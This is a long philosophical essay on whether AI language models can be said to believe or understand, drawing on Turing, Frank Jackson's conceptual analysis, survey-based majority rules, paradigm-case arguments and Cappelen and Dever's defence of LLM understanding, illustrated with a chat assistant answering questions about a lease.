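# Ordinary usage, conceptual analysis, and whether AI systems believe or understand

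## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

People who use chat assistants often say that the assistant knows a fact, believes something false or has understood a request. Others, including some who know just as much about how the assistants work, deny all of this. The disagreement is partly about the machines and partly about the words "believe" and "understand". Conceptual analysis is the philosophical work of determining what it takes for something to fall under a concept, and philosophers disagree about how much ordinary usage can contribute to it. Ordinary usage here means how competent speakers apply a word and how they would apply it to cases described to them.

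The British mathematician Alan Turing ran into the difficulty in the first paragraph of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper that shaped the later debate. He asked whether machines can think, and observed that one might begin by defining "machine" and "think" according to the normal use of the words. He thought this dangerous, because if common use fixes the meaning, the answer would have to come from "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", which he called absurd. He replaced the question with one about an imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man who tries to pass for a woman and a woman who tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often if a machine took the man's part.

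Nine pages later, Turing returned to usage. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He did not say that these future speakers would be right. He had refused to let a poll answer the question, and his prediction is consistent with that refusal only if what people say about machines is separate from what is true of them.

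### What a system does, what a word requires, what people say

Turing's second, more exact forecast was that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of around a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. (The figure is part of the forecast, not a pass mark for the test, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out.) Observation can check this forecast. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk with a person and a machine at once for five minutes and then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 per cent of the time when its instructions told it to play a humanlike character. Without the character, the rate fell to 36 per cent, according to UC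 San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Interrogators were therefore right in 27 per cent of games with the character and 64 per cent without it, both within Turing's limit, though a quarter of a century after his date.

Someone can accept all these figures and still deny that GPT-4.5 thinks. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two experimenters, told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models won by making the kind of mistakes people make. Hardly anyone would say that a paragraph about playing a character gave the model the ability to think. A defender of the test could answer that the model could already think and the paragraph only made this visible, since a system might think and still play the game badly. Turing himself allowed that machines might do something which "ought to be described as thinking" but was very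 different from what a person does, and he called this objection a very strong one. But "ought to be described" presupposes a standard for using the word "thinking", and neither the rules of the game nor the way people spoke in 1950 supplied one. Turing also admitted that he could not drop the original question altogether, because people would disagree about whether his game was a fair substitute for it.

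Arguments about such standards are common and quite different from experiments. In a comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that current systems already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's article for UC San Diego, their case depends heavily on what general intelligence does not require. It does not require perfection, since no person is perfect, or mastery of every task, a human kind of mind or superhuman abilities. The comment also cites performances, including gold-medal results at olympiads, but a critic who thought that intelligence needs a body could accept those results and still reject the conclusion. Chen and his colleagues respond by disputing that requirement, pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose severe physical limits did not reduce his intelligence.

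Turing's forecast about what people would say has done less well. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) separates two things that Turing treated as one, the use of words and general educated opinion. He holds that the use of words has changed. "Machines can think" once sounded like a contradiction in terms, and a 1958 Merriam-Webster dictionary still made lack of intelligence part of one definition of "machine", but few people hear a contradiction now. He thinks it is not yet general educated opinion that machines have passed the Turing test. Many people are ready to contradict the claim that machines think. In Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, the critic Gary Marcus grants that the systems arguably pass the test but calls them "deeply flawed imitators".

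Counting sentences is also a poor guide to what speakers mean. "My phone thinks I'm in Paris" is shorthand for a fault in the phone's location data. A literal attribution is a statement that a system believes or understands something, meant as true rather than as metaphor or shorthand. Only literal attributions bear on whether the system believes anything. News From The States reported on a study which found that news writers pair "AI" and "ChatGPT" with mental verbs less often than earlier commentary had suggested, and that several of the pairings, such as "AI needs", looked more humanizing than they were. Researchers also survey people directly about whether AI systems believe or understand things, and the results depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

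### Words, concepts and cases

A word is part of a language, whereas a concept is part of thought. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, gives the example of someone who thinks that birds fly, using a concept of birds and a concept of flying. Different words can express the same concept, as the English "believe" and the German "glauben" can, and one word can express more than one concept, as "bank" does. The application of a concept is the range of actual and possible things that fall under it, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its "possible-worlds extension". Possible cases matter here because the concept of belief applied, or failed to apply, to talking machines before anybody had built one.

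People may change how they use a word because it has come to express a different concept, or because they have corrected a mistake while keeping the same concept. "Computer" changed in the first way. Rapaport notes that in Turing's 1936 writing the word referred only to human beings who calculated, but by 1950 Turing had to distinguish "human computers" from "digital computers". A clerk who said in 1936 that every computer was a person was right, and remained right about that use of the word after it came to express a wider concept that included machines. By contrast, a person who learns that whales are mammals and stops calling them fish is usually said to keep the same concept and correct a mistake about whales. If everyone began tomorrow to say that chat assistants understand, it would still be an open question which kind of change had occurred.

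The same distinction helps with the Gallup poll. Turing gave no argument for calling it absurd, but a later passage of his paper suggests one. The machines most people had met were ugly, served one narrow purpose and were useless for anything else, and he suspected that people generalised from these to all possible machines. A pollster who asked them whether machines can think would have collected guesses about what machines can do, mixed with habits of speech. To separate the two, the pollster could describe a particular machine in full and ask only whether the word "think" applies to it. The answer would be a case verdict, a speaker's judgement that a word does or does not apply to a described case. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson bases his method of analysis on considered verdicts of this kind, and a survey of them would be much less obviously absurd.

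### The lease

Such a survey needs a case, and the one that follows involves a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to continue text. Engineers adjust a very large neural network until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing. Companies build chat assistants on top of such models, with further training and instructions that make the output read like one side of a conversation.

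A tenant pastes her lease into a chat assistant and asks when the deposit is due. The assistant correctly answers 1 March. It adds, also correctly, that a payment on 3 March would be late and that the landlord could then charge the fee set out in a later clause, though this isn't stated in any single sentence of the lease. She then rephrases her first question, asking for the last day on which she can hand over the security money. The assistant replies that she has until 15 March, when the tenancy begins, which is wrong and contradicts its earlier answers. Her brother and her flatmate have both read the whole exchange, and they have the same knowledge of how LLMs work. Her brother says that the assistant believes the deposit is due on 1 March, understands the lease tolerably well and slipped once. Her flatmate says that it neither believes nor understands anything.

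If they had disagreed about whether the assistant wrote "1 March" or "1 May", they could have scrolled up to check. If they had wondered how often it would contradict itself, they could have asked the question in a hundred different ways and counted the contradictions. Those would be factual disputes, in which the parties disagree about the facts and further ordinary information would settle the matter. In a conceptual dispute, the parties agree on the relevant facts but disagree about whether a concept applies to them. The description of the lease case uses words like "answers" and "replies", which people also use for ticket machines, because saying that the assistant "forgot" the date would assume that the brother is right.

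The two sorts of dispute are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Suppose the flatmate explains that believing a date means having one stored record of it, which every answer about the date draws on. Researchers who can examine the model's internal workings might then find out whether it has such a record. The same thing happens with "understand". According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a machine can count as understanding on some accounts but not on those that require a satisfactory internal model of the world. Whether a given system has such a model is a factual question, but nobody knows that it is the relevant one until someone has said what understanding requires. The brother and the flatmate may also be using one word for two different concepts. Both can then be right, and their remaining disagreement is about which concept the word should express.

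"Believe" and "understand" need separate treatment. A child whose mother tells her that the deposit is due on 1 March can believe it without understanding anything about leases. Turing was concerned with understanding when he compared his game to an oral examination, which examiners use to discover whether a candidate "really understands" something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet. The candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The tenant's second question tested the assistant's understanding in a similar way, and the assistant failed, though it had done well on the question about late payment.

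Researchers divide much as the brother and the flatmate do. The brother might cite the economist Alex Smolin, whose *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, reads it as a degree of belief, and checks whether it predicts the model's answers to new prompts. It predicts the answers of highly capable models well enough that Smolin finds such models "usefully described as holding beliefs". By that standard the answer of 15 March is a failed prediction, which counts against the belief about the deposit without ruling it out. The flatmate could cite *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which argues that training throughout rewards the prediction of tokens, the small units into which a model's text divides, so any beliefs the model had would concern statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, a person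 who hears "Jackson Heights" takes it to refer to a neighbourhood in Queens and works out an answer from there, whereas the model retrieves information about sequences of tokens. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the slogans of both camps. It credits current models with "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains" but denies that they have the stable internal state that humanlike understanding would need. The three works disagree about some facts, but much of their disagreement comes from what each counts as a belief or as understanding.

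### What might settle it

Ordinary usage is one candidate for settling the question. Competent speakers gave "believe" and "understand" their meanings, so if nearly all of them agreed with the brother after hearing the lease case fully described, it would be odd to tell them that they had misapplied their own word. They might still have done so, because speakers can be hasty or misled by a fluent style. A theory of what belief or understanding requires might therefore be a better candidate. It would explain the clear cases and apply to the doubtful ones, even against the majority's verdict if necessary. But theorists have produced several such theories, and they test them against clear cases that are themselves verdicts about when the word applies.

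What a word applies to may depend on the nature of the thing itself, as it seems to with water. People used the word for centuries before chemists found that water is H2O, and a clear liquid with some other composition would not be water however many people called it that. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, reports the view that people have the concept of water partly through their dealings with H2O and through deferring to experts. If belief resembles water in this respect, research on minds could show what all believers have in common, and then whether the assistant has it too. But while chemists had samples that everyone agreed were water, the agreed samples of belief come mostly from humans, who share both a biology and a way of using information, and we can't tell from the samples alone which of the two makes them believers.

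The existing concept may also not settle the lease case. People would then have to decide how to extend the word, and their decision could suit their purposes well or badly. Turing thought people already do something like this with each other. Nobody can feel another person's thoughts, so instead of arguing endlessly about whether others think, people keep up "the polite convention that everyone thinks". A convention for machines could be stricter. It might reserve "understands" for systems whose answers stay the same when a question is reworded. Whoever proposed it would have to say how many slips to allow, and why a tenant who made the same slip would still be said to understand.

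## Modest conceptual analysis

Suppose an engineer gave the brother and the flatmate a complete physical description of the assistant that answered the questions about the lease, including every number in its network and every operation of its chips. The description would not contain the words "believe" or "understand". The brother could say that it described the assistant's beliefs in other terms, and the flatmate could say that there were no beliefs to describe. Neither could use the description to refute the other without some account of what a belief is. Frank Jackson's *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) starts from a general version of this difficulty. Stich and Weinberg, who criticise the book in *Jackson's Empirical Assumptions* (2001), still called it by far the most sophisticated defence of conceptual analysis anyone had offered.

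### Finding beliefs in a physical world

Jackson uses the term "serious metaphysics" for the attempt to give a complete account of what exists and what it is like using only a few basic ingredients. Physicalism is the standard example, since its ingredients are the objects, properties and laws that physics describes. A physicalist must either show how everything else people talk about, from colours to beliefs, fits into the physical account or deny that it exists. Jackson calls this the location problem. Laurence and Margolis (2003), in *Concepts and Conceptual Analysis*, think this choice is too narrow, because a metaphysician can always add to the list of ingredients. Someone who counted belief as basic would not need to locate it, though she would also have given up physicalism.

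Jackson holds that a thing has a place in the physical story only if the story entails it. His argument uses the idea of a minimal physical duplicate of our world, a possible world with all the physical objects, properties and laws of ours and nothing that these don't require. He takes physicalism to be the claim that any such duplicate matches our world in every respect, including mental life. Let P be a complete physical description that is true of our world and its minimal physical duplicates but of no other world, and let B be any truth about what somebody believes. If physicalism is true, every world where P is true matches ours in all respects, so B is true there too. P therefore entails B, by which Jackson means only that there is no possible world where P is true and B is false.

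So a physicalist who says that the tenant has beliefs must accept that physical facts somehow guarantee them. The proof doesn't show which facts those are. Jackson argues that to find out, she needs to know what counts as a belief, which she learns by asking which possible situations the word covers. *From Metaphysics to Ethics* compares her to a bounty hunter. *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), a handout for a Harvard course on philosophical method, reports Jackson's point that bounty hunters are after a person, not a handbill, but won't get far unless they attend to how the handbill represents that person.

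Jackson uses water as an example. Chemists can establish that H2O covers most of the Earth, and that H2O is the "watery stuff" we are acquainted with, roughly the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills the rivers. Neither statement contains the word "water". We get a third premise, that water is the watery stuff we are acquainted with, by reflecting on the word, and we can then conclude that water covers most of the Earth. Speakers could have accepted this third premise long before they knew any chemistry. On this account, a word can apply to things because of their hidden composition and still be open to analysis, since the speakers' concept makes that composition matter. Laurence and Margolis doubt that people have such premises available without investigation. They point out that people had the concept of bubonic plague while wrongly taking its symptoms for an infallible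 sign of the disease or attributing it to supernatural causes.

An analyst who supplies only the third premise plays what Jackson calls the modest role. She says what "water" covers and leaves others to find out whether any exists. Analysis becomes immodest when someone uses it to establish what the world is like. The handout's example is four-dimensionalism, the view that objects extend through time as they do through space. Arguing that four-dimensionalism is false because things change would be immodest. The modest claim is only that *if* things change, four-dimensionalism is false. A four-dimensionalist can accept this and deny that anything changes in the relevant sense.

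There is also an immodest argument about the assistant. People say that it believes the deposit is due on 1 March, and believing something requires a stored record of it, so there must be a stored record of the date in the network. A modest analyst could defend the claim that belief requires a stored record, but she would leave it to the engineer to determine whether the network contains one. *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* objects that even the modest role has immodest results. If analysis showed that knowledge is reliably produced true belief, then anyone who found a reliably produced true belief could claim to have found knowledge, whatever sceptics might say. This is right, but analysis would not have told him that the belief was true and reliably produced. Similarly, an analysis of belief could never show by itself that the assistant believes something, but it might do so together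 with the engineer's file.

### Verdicts as evidence of a folk theory

Modest conceptual analysis concerns words as ordinary speakers use them. Jackson grants Humpty Dumpty's point that we may mean what we like by our words, but adds that if we want an audience, we "had better mean what they mean". If a philosopher told the flatmate that assistants have beliefs in some private sense of "belief", she could agree and still deny what she denied before.

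Most speakers can't define "belief" or "knowledge", but they can say whether the word fits a particular case. Jackson thinks these judgments show what guides each speaker's use of a word. Where different people's judgments agree, he thinks they reveal a shared folk theory, the largely unspoken assumptions behind ordinary use. He argues that our sorting of things into categories "is not done at random and is not a miracle", so there must be patterns in it, even if they are hard to find.

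Jackson (2024), in *Conceptual Analysis*, his entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives a counterexample to the natural account of knowledge as true, justified belief. In his example, you glance at a station clock in a country famous for its reliable station clocks. The clock shows noon, so you believe that it is noon, and it is. Unknown to you, the clock stopped at noon yesterday. Your belief is true and you have a good reason for it, but it seems clear that you don't know the time. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published the first well-known ones in 1963. A speaker who gives this verdict has found a counterexample to the definition, even if she has no better definition to offer. Similarly, a glass packed in cotton wool is brittle although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it, which is a counterexample to defining a brittle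 glass as one that would break easily if dropped.

Jackson recognises various reasons for discounting a person's first response, and he looks for "the hypothesis that best makes sense" of the responses taken together (quoted in Yablo's *Red, Bitter, Best*). He also says that there is "nothing sacrosanct about folk theory". If people's concept of free action turned out to be incompatible with a world in which earlier events determine later ones, we might replace it with a similar concept that was compatible. By the standard that section one applied to "computer", we would be changing the concept rather than correcting a mistake.

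An analysis built from a speaker's verdicts can be untidy and incomplete. Kingsbury and McKeown-Green (2008), in *Jackson's Armchair*, a qualified defence of Jackson's method, say that if you describe a scenario to a speaker in enough detail, she can tell you that the concept applies, that it doesn't, or that she is unsure. On their account, the right analysis of the concept as she uses it is a full description of her responses to all possible cases. It might be a patchwork of conditions or an infinitely long list, and it may be "noncommittal on certain matters". If a speaker has no view about whether a robot's painting is art, she may have consulted her concept properly and found that it doesn't settle the question.

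Jackson said that people sometimes asked him, as if raising a major objection, why he didn't advocate serious opinion polls. "My answer is that I do," he wrote, "when it is necessary." He thought it seldom was, because a teacher who puts a Gettier case to a class is already doing fieldwork, and because we often know that our own verdicts are typical and can generalise from them. He regards Gettier's paper as a survey too, since it invited its readers to agree that the people in its examples lacked knowledge. Stich and Weinberg object that nobody has shown that such verdicts come from a theory, or that philosophers' own verdicts are typical. In *On Gettier holdouts*, Jackson later discussed evidence that many people do attribute knowledge in Gettier cases. He argued that there is no single right way to react to this evidence, and that experimental philosophy, which studies such verdicts by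 survey and experiment, is closer to conceptual analysis than people often think.

Polls do seem to conflict with another of his claims, that the results of analysis are a priori, or knowable without investigating the world. The philosopher Mark Balaguer has a good answer. Once you know what "bachelors are unmarried men" means, you need no further investigation to see that it is true. But it is an ordinary empirical fact that English speakers use "bachelor" to mean unmarried man. We overlook this because we can consult our own judgments about the word, and Balaguer invites anyone who doubts that the fact is empirical to try working out what a Hungarian word means.

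### The majority rule

Jackson never reduces his method to a procedure, but a simple one suggests itself, and it gives Turing's Gallup poll a respectable form:

1. Describe the case fully, in words that leave the answer open.
2. Ask competent speakers whether the word applies to it.
3. Set aside verdicts that rest on mistakes of fact or logic.
4. Count the rest. A clear majority fixes whether the concept applies, and a split leaves the matter open.

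This is the majority rule. Jackson also describes possible cases and asks about them, though he usually begins by asking himself. He discounts some responses too, but he does not say that only mistakes of fact and logic are grounds for doing so. The final step extends his view further. He remarks that teachers get the same answer to Gettier cases "in the vast majority of cases", but he sets no threshold and has no rule that a majority wins.

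Looking for the best hypothesis can also give a different result from following the majority. Suppose most speakers said that the assistant in the lease case had a belief, but the same people denied belief in twenty other cases that differed only in trivial details, such as the assistant's name. The hypothesis that best explained all their responses would imply that the lease verdict was a mistake, but a majority count on the lease case alone would not reveal this. Anyone who uses the majority rule should therefore ask about several versions of a case.

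Jackson's treatment of ethics shows why the discounts should be narrow. He relies on "mature" folk morality, the point that folk morality would reach after debate and critical reflection, rather than on what people now think about right and wrong. Yablo objects that the debate might go badly, with people giving in to self-interest or bad analogies, so Jackson must mean reasonable debate. But "reasonable" also needs analysis, and if it means whatever people would call reasonable after reasonable reflection, the account is circular. A survey about belief could become circular in the same way. If a speaker thinks that an employee is typing the assistant's answers, she has her facts wrong, and we can say so without any theory of belief. If she says that nothing can believe anything unless it once had a childhood, she has made no mistake of this kind, so her verdict counts, and a pollster who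 discarded it as confused would be counting only the people who shared his view.

Balaguer (2015), in *Conceptual analysis and x-phi*, comes closest to defending the majority rule outright. He holds that only facts about ordinary speakers, in particular about how they intend to use a word, settle questions about a concept. He admits that many philosophers who work on such questions disagree. His example is the theory that a person has free will if and only if that person can dunk a basketball. He argues that the theory is absurd because it has nothing to do with what people mean by "free will", not because anything is wrong with the concept of being able to dunk a basketball. If what people mean were irrelevant, it would be hard to see how anyone could object to the theory.

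That argument shows only that usage matters. To show that nothing else does, Balaguer considers other candidates for what makes an analysis correct. A definition of "reasonable doubt" might help juries convict more of the guilty and fewer of the innocent. That would be a reason to put it in the judge's instructions, but it would not show what a reasonable doubt is. The right analysis also doesn't have to make a concept coherent. Some philosophers argue that free will is impossible because the concept contradicts itself, and they are surely not misusing the word. Others hold that if usage fits two concepts equally well, the word expresses the more natural one, which groups things that are more alike. Balaguer calls this a cheat. On his view, the word is ours, and if we haven't done anything to choose between the two concepts, it is indeterminate which we mean. He concedes that he can't prove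 his list of candidates complete.

Balaguer gives no threshold for a majority, but he advises pollsters to ask whether a particular decision was free rather than what free will is. He warns that people without training often guess at what they take to be the objectively correct answer and don't realise that the answer is "within them". Training might fix this, but it might also change what they mean by the term.

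Kingsbury and McKeown-Green accept that Jackson's metaphysician needs to consult judgments about possible cases, but they think Jackson is wrong to treat this as a study of the meaning of ordinary language. They describe conceptual analysis as reflection on a concept that belongs to some human practice, such as jazz or mathematics. If they are right, a survey of English speakers in general may sample the wrong people for some concepts.

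### Why the majority makes the verdict correct

On the majority rule, the way most people use a word settles what it applies to, just as votes settle who wins an election. The candidate with the most votes has won, and there is no further fact about who really won that the voters might have missed. Jurors' agreement that a defendant took the money, by contrast, is only evidence that he did, and all twelve could be wrong. To use Balaguer's example, it would be nonsense to tell people that although everyone uses "cat" for certain small animals, it really refers to bowling balls, since only the way people use the word ever connected it with cats.

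A survey of a hundred people is evidence of how competent speakers in general would judge, though an unlucky sample can mislead. The correct verdict is whatever most of those speakers would give once they had the facts and had thought the matter over. Balaguer would say instead that the speakers' intentions determine which verdict is correct, and would treat their verdicts as evidence of those intentions. A tired or careless speaker may give a verdict that doesn't match her own intentions, which is one reason to discount hasty answers. But on his view too, once the speakers' intentions are clear, there is no further fact for them to be wrong about.

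This holds only for questions about what a word covers. Balaguer agrees that it would be ludicrous to poll people on whether abstract objects such as numbers exist, because there is no plausible account of how their opinions could track the facts. It would be equally pointless to poll them on whether the assistant will contradict itself tomorrow. The rule is an answer to Turing's objection to a Gallup poll only if the description of the case has already settled every question of that sort.

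Some philosophers accept a weaker claim, which Weinberg and Crowley discuss, that intuitions are partly but not strictly constitutive of our concepts. This would make it unlikely that our verdicts were wrong across all cases. Weinberg and Crowley reply that this support is rough and generic, and that philosophers can't use it as they want to without further criteria for choosing between theories. The majority rule needs more than the weaker claim, because it lets a single count settle a single case. *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* makes a similar point about Jackson, who says that if you give up too many commonsense beliefs about a thing, you have changed the subject. That would show that folk theory constrains what counts as a belief, but not that it decides every case, since a community could be wrong about one strange case without changing the subject.

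### Solid chairs, prime numbers and intelligent machines

The examples in Jackson's encyclopedia entry are a good test of a majority rule, though the entry doesn't mention one. According to atomic theory, a chair is a lattice of widely separated particles held in place by forces. This shows that the chair isn't solid if being solid means filling all the space within a thing's boundaries, but not if it means resisting intrusion and deformation. Jackson thinks it plausible that before atomic theory the ordinary concept was indeterminate between the two, because it hadn't occurred to anyone that things which resist intrusion might be full of gaps. When the theory arrived, the sensible response was to settle on the second meaning, so that chairs and the foundations of houses would still count as solid.

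The majority rule may give a different history. If someone had described a gappy chair to people in 1800 and asked whether it was solid, I suspect—

and it is only a suspicion—that most of them would have said yes. By the majority rule, the concept would then have covered gappy chairs all along, and physicists would simply have discovered something surprising about solid things. The rule counts what speakers would say about cases nobody has yet thought of, so it leaves less room for indeterminacy than Jackson does. He could reply that people who hear of such a case for the first time may be deciding how to extend the word, and that their answers then don't report what the concept already covered. A count of answers can't distinguish the two. The same doubt arises when people first hear how an LLM works and have to say whether it believes anything.

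The number one is a harder example for the rule. According to Jackson, many people say that it is prime, and mathematicians left the question open for some years before deciding that it isn't. They wanted every whole number greater than one to break down into primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. If one were prime, twelve would break down not only into 2 × 2 × 3 but also into 1 × 2 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 3, and so on. Jackson calls the decision conceptual engineering, which means changing or replacing a concept so that it serves some purpose better. He says the same of Georg Cantor's account of size for infinite sets. Cantor counted two sets as the same size if their members can be paired one to one. By that test there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since each whole number pairs with its double. Cantor wasn't trying to capture what people already meant by "same size",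 so a poll of their verdicts wouldn't have counted against his account.

If a clear majority of people said that one is prime, the rule would seem to give the wrong answer. Its defender can reply that most of us learned the word "prime" in mathematics lessons and mean to use it as mathematicians do. Someone who calls one prime is then making a factual mistake about how mathematicians use the word, so her answer isn't counted. This is a fair reply for "prime", but it doesn't carry over easily to "believe", which children learn at home and not from psychologists.

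Jackson compares intelligence with solidity. He writes that we need a view of what intelligence requires to debate whether some AI system is intelligent, but that any view we have plausibly "leaves some matters open". To that extent the concept is indeterminate, and we can settle the open matters in the light of future developments in AI. He doesn't say which matters are open or how we should settle them, nor does he say that belief and understanding are open in the same way. He cites no survey and relies on his own sense of the concept of intelligence, as his method allows when one's own case is typical.

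### Counting verdicts on the lease

To apply the rule to the lease, a pollster would show people the whole exchange, including the wrong answer of 15 March, with a plain account of how the model produces its text that could not use the words "knows", "thinks" or "remembers". She would ask separately whether the assistant believed, when it gave its first answer, that the deposit was due on 1 March, and whether it understood the lease. People could answer yes, no or unsure.

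Suppose 112 people reply to the question about belief. Seven think an employee typed the answers. Three misread the exchange and think the assistant first said 1 May. Two say that only living things have beliefs and that the assistant isn't alive, but that it has a belief anyway. The pollster excludes these twelve, leaving 100.

If 90 of the hundred say yes and 10 say no, the assistant believed that the deposit was due on 1 March, and the flatmate has misapplied the word, though she may have been right about everything that goes on inside the machine. The result doesn't show that the network contains a stored record of the date, or that the assistant feels anything, unless the description already included that. It also applies only to systems that fit the description, and engineers would have to determine whether a particular product does.

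If 52 say yes and 48 say no, the rule leaves the matter open, partly because the sample is small. With a hundred people chosen at random, the margin of error on a figure near 50 per cent is about ten percentage points either way, so another hundred might easily have voted 48 to 52. (At 90 per cent the margin is about six points, too small to threaten the majority.) If the pollster asked 10,000 people, the margin would shrink to about one point, and a result of 52 to 48 would make her confident that slightly more than half of all speakers say yes. But 52 per cent is enough to win an election only because the voters have agreed beforehand to accept the result, and speakers have made no such agreement about "believe". When nearly half of them, knowing all the facts, refuse to apply the word, there is no common practice for the flatmate to have broken. The poll doesn't show whether the two camps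 share one indeterminate concept or have two different ones.

It is unclear whether a 70 to 30 split counts as a clear majority under the rule. Any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and in a vote near it, one speaker's change of mind would determine whether the assistant had a belief. A defender can say that "clear majority" is vague in the way that "tall" is, but that 90 percent clearly qualifies and 52 percent clearly doesn't. The results for belief and understanding may also differ. If people voted 90 to 10 on belief and 52 to 48 on understanding, the brother would be right that the assistant believed the deposit was due on 1 March, but it would remain open whether the assistant had understood the lease that the date came from.

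## The view that everyday practice has authority without a theory

Some philosophers hold that everyday competence with "believes" and "understands" is all anybody needs to know when the words apply. On this view, the brother's claim about the assistant doesn't have to wait for a poll. He has been able to tell what people believe since he was about four, without defining "believe" or counting anyone's verdicts. The majority rule counts only judgments about described cases, but he does more with the word than that. He relies on what his sister believes about the rent, corrects her when she has it wrong, and takes back "he believes it" when someone turns out to have been bluffing. If a theory contradicted this competence, these philosophers would reject the theory.

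### The paradigm case argument

Ordinary language philosophy took this attitude to many philosophical problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Language Philosophy* describes it as a method, the close study of how people use expressions, especially the philosophically troublesome ones. The movement peaked in the mid-twentieth century, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* closely associates it with an argument that the British philosopher Antony Flew applied to free will. In his example, which The Information Philosopher's *The Paradigm-Case Argument* retells, a man marries the girl he wants to marry, under no social pressure. The argument needs two premises:

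1. People teach and learn the phrase "of his own free will" by means of cases like this wedding.
2. If a phrase gets its meaning from certain cases, it is true of those cases.

Weddings like this one happen, so people sometimes act of their own free will.

The first premise is plausible because definitions explain words only with other words, so at some point a learner needs examples. The second is supported by asking what the sceptic means by "freely" when he denies that the man at the wedding acted freely. If the sceptic means something of his own, his denial doesn't contradict what everyone else says. Flew thought that mastering this argument was "the clue to the whole business". Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, took the business to be settling old philosophical problems for good by appealing to the ordinary uses of words.

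Even an imaginary example can count against a claim that something is logically impossible. The encyclopedia entry *Paradigm-Case Argument* considers a sceptic who thinks it logically impossible to justify a general law by observation. He must deny that any evidence we could imagine would justify accepting the law of gravitation, and that is hard to believe. The entry contrasts him with people who doubt free choice because the behavioural sciences predict so much of what we do. Doubts about AI divide in the same way. Someone who says that no machine could conceivably understand anything has to say it of every machine in fiction. The flatmate's doubt concerns how this particular assistant works, so an imaginary machine can't remove it.

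The standard objection is to the second premise. In a village that believed in witchcraft, children learned the word "witch" partly by having a certain old woman pointed out to them. She was as good an example as the village had, but she wasn't a witch. A defender can answer that the adults also told the children what witches do, such as making pacts with the devil, and that the woman didn't fit this description. "Red" comes with no such description, and it is hard to see how all the standard examples of red things could turn out not to be red. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves open whether "free will" is more like "witch" or more like "red", and the examples alone can't settle that. According to the philosopher Oswald Hanfling, critics of ordinary language philosophy came to think the argument so bad that they would dismiss anything they recognised as an instance of it.

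The argument is stronger when applied to belief. If a theorist announced that no human being had ever believed anything, the tenant's belief that she has signed a lease would be a good reason to doubt the theory. But the assistant isn't a paradigm case of a believer as she is, because nobody taught the brother the word "believe" by pointing to a chatbot. A child learning to talk today may well hear that ChatGPT thinks it will rain, along with similar remarks about her grandmother, and for her the assistant could be a paradigm too. She might then have the brother's concept, or a wider one, as happened with "computer". We can't tell which from the argument, because it takes the examples as given. Anyone who wants to rely on practice needs another way to justify extending the word from people to the assistant.

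### Two ways of starting from practice

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers of language Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that we can tell whether an AI system understands by observing what it does. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. Cappelen and Dever treat this as an observation, and as a better starting point than any theory of mind or description of the computation. A biologist who wants to study frogs begins by finding some, which people could do long before they knew any genetics. To learn whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we get some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. If we had to settle what a language is first, we would never find out, since linguists still disagree about the grammar of every human language.

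Cappelen and Dever argue from this observation to the rest of the mind through a series of inferences. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. If something reliably gets many different questions about a subject right, it has knowledge of that subject, and whatever it knows it also believes. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that LLMs are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents", though they leave consciousness out of the discussion. In the lease case, the brother could use the first inferences, but the inference from answers to knowledge requires reliability, and the assistant gave two different dates for one deposit. He would need to know how it did on many more questions about the lease.

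They offer all this as evidence and deny that it rests on functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in having the right functional organisation. This helps them respond to John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man in a room who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following a rulebook. The case shows that good answers can occur without understanding. But if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the bare possibility that he is innocent doesn't make us less confident that he did it. A sceptic has to identify something the man in the room lacks, show that understanding requires it, and show that LLMs lack it too.

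For readers who don't accept the observation, Cappelen and Dever add an argument about human reliability. They say people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and would be right well over 99 per cent of the time. People don't think refrigerators have beliefs, for example. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules, may have fooled a few people, but never for long. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the judgment of users all over the world that LLMs understand them is strong evidence that LLMs do.

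The weakness of this argument is that the success rate comes from a time, ending only a few years ago, when almost everything that could keep up a long and sensible conversation was human. Someone who judged by fluency alone would have been right nearly every time, and would have had no warning that the method might fail on a machine built to produce fluent text. Cappelen and Dever consider whether we detect people and only infer that they have minds. They reply that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. That is a good reason to think that bodies don't matter much to our judgements, but these creatures usually talk, so the examples don't show whether we are detecting minds or just fluent speech.

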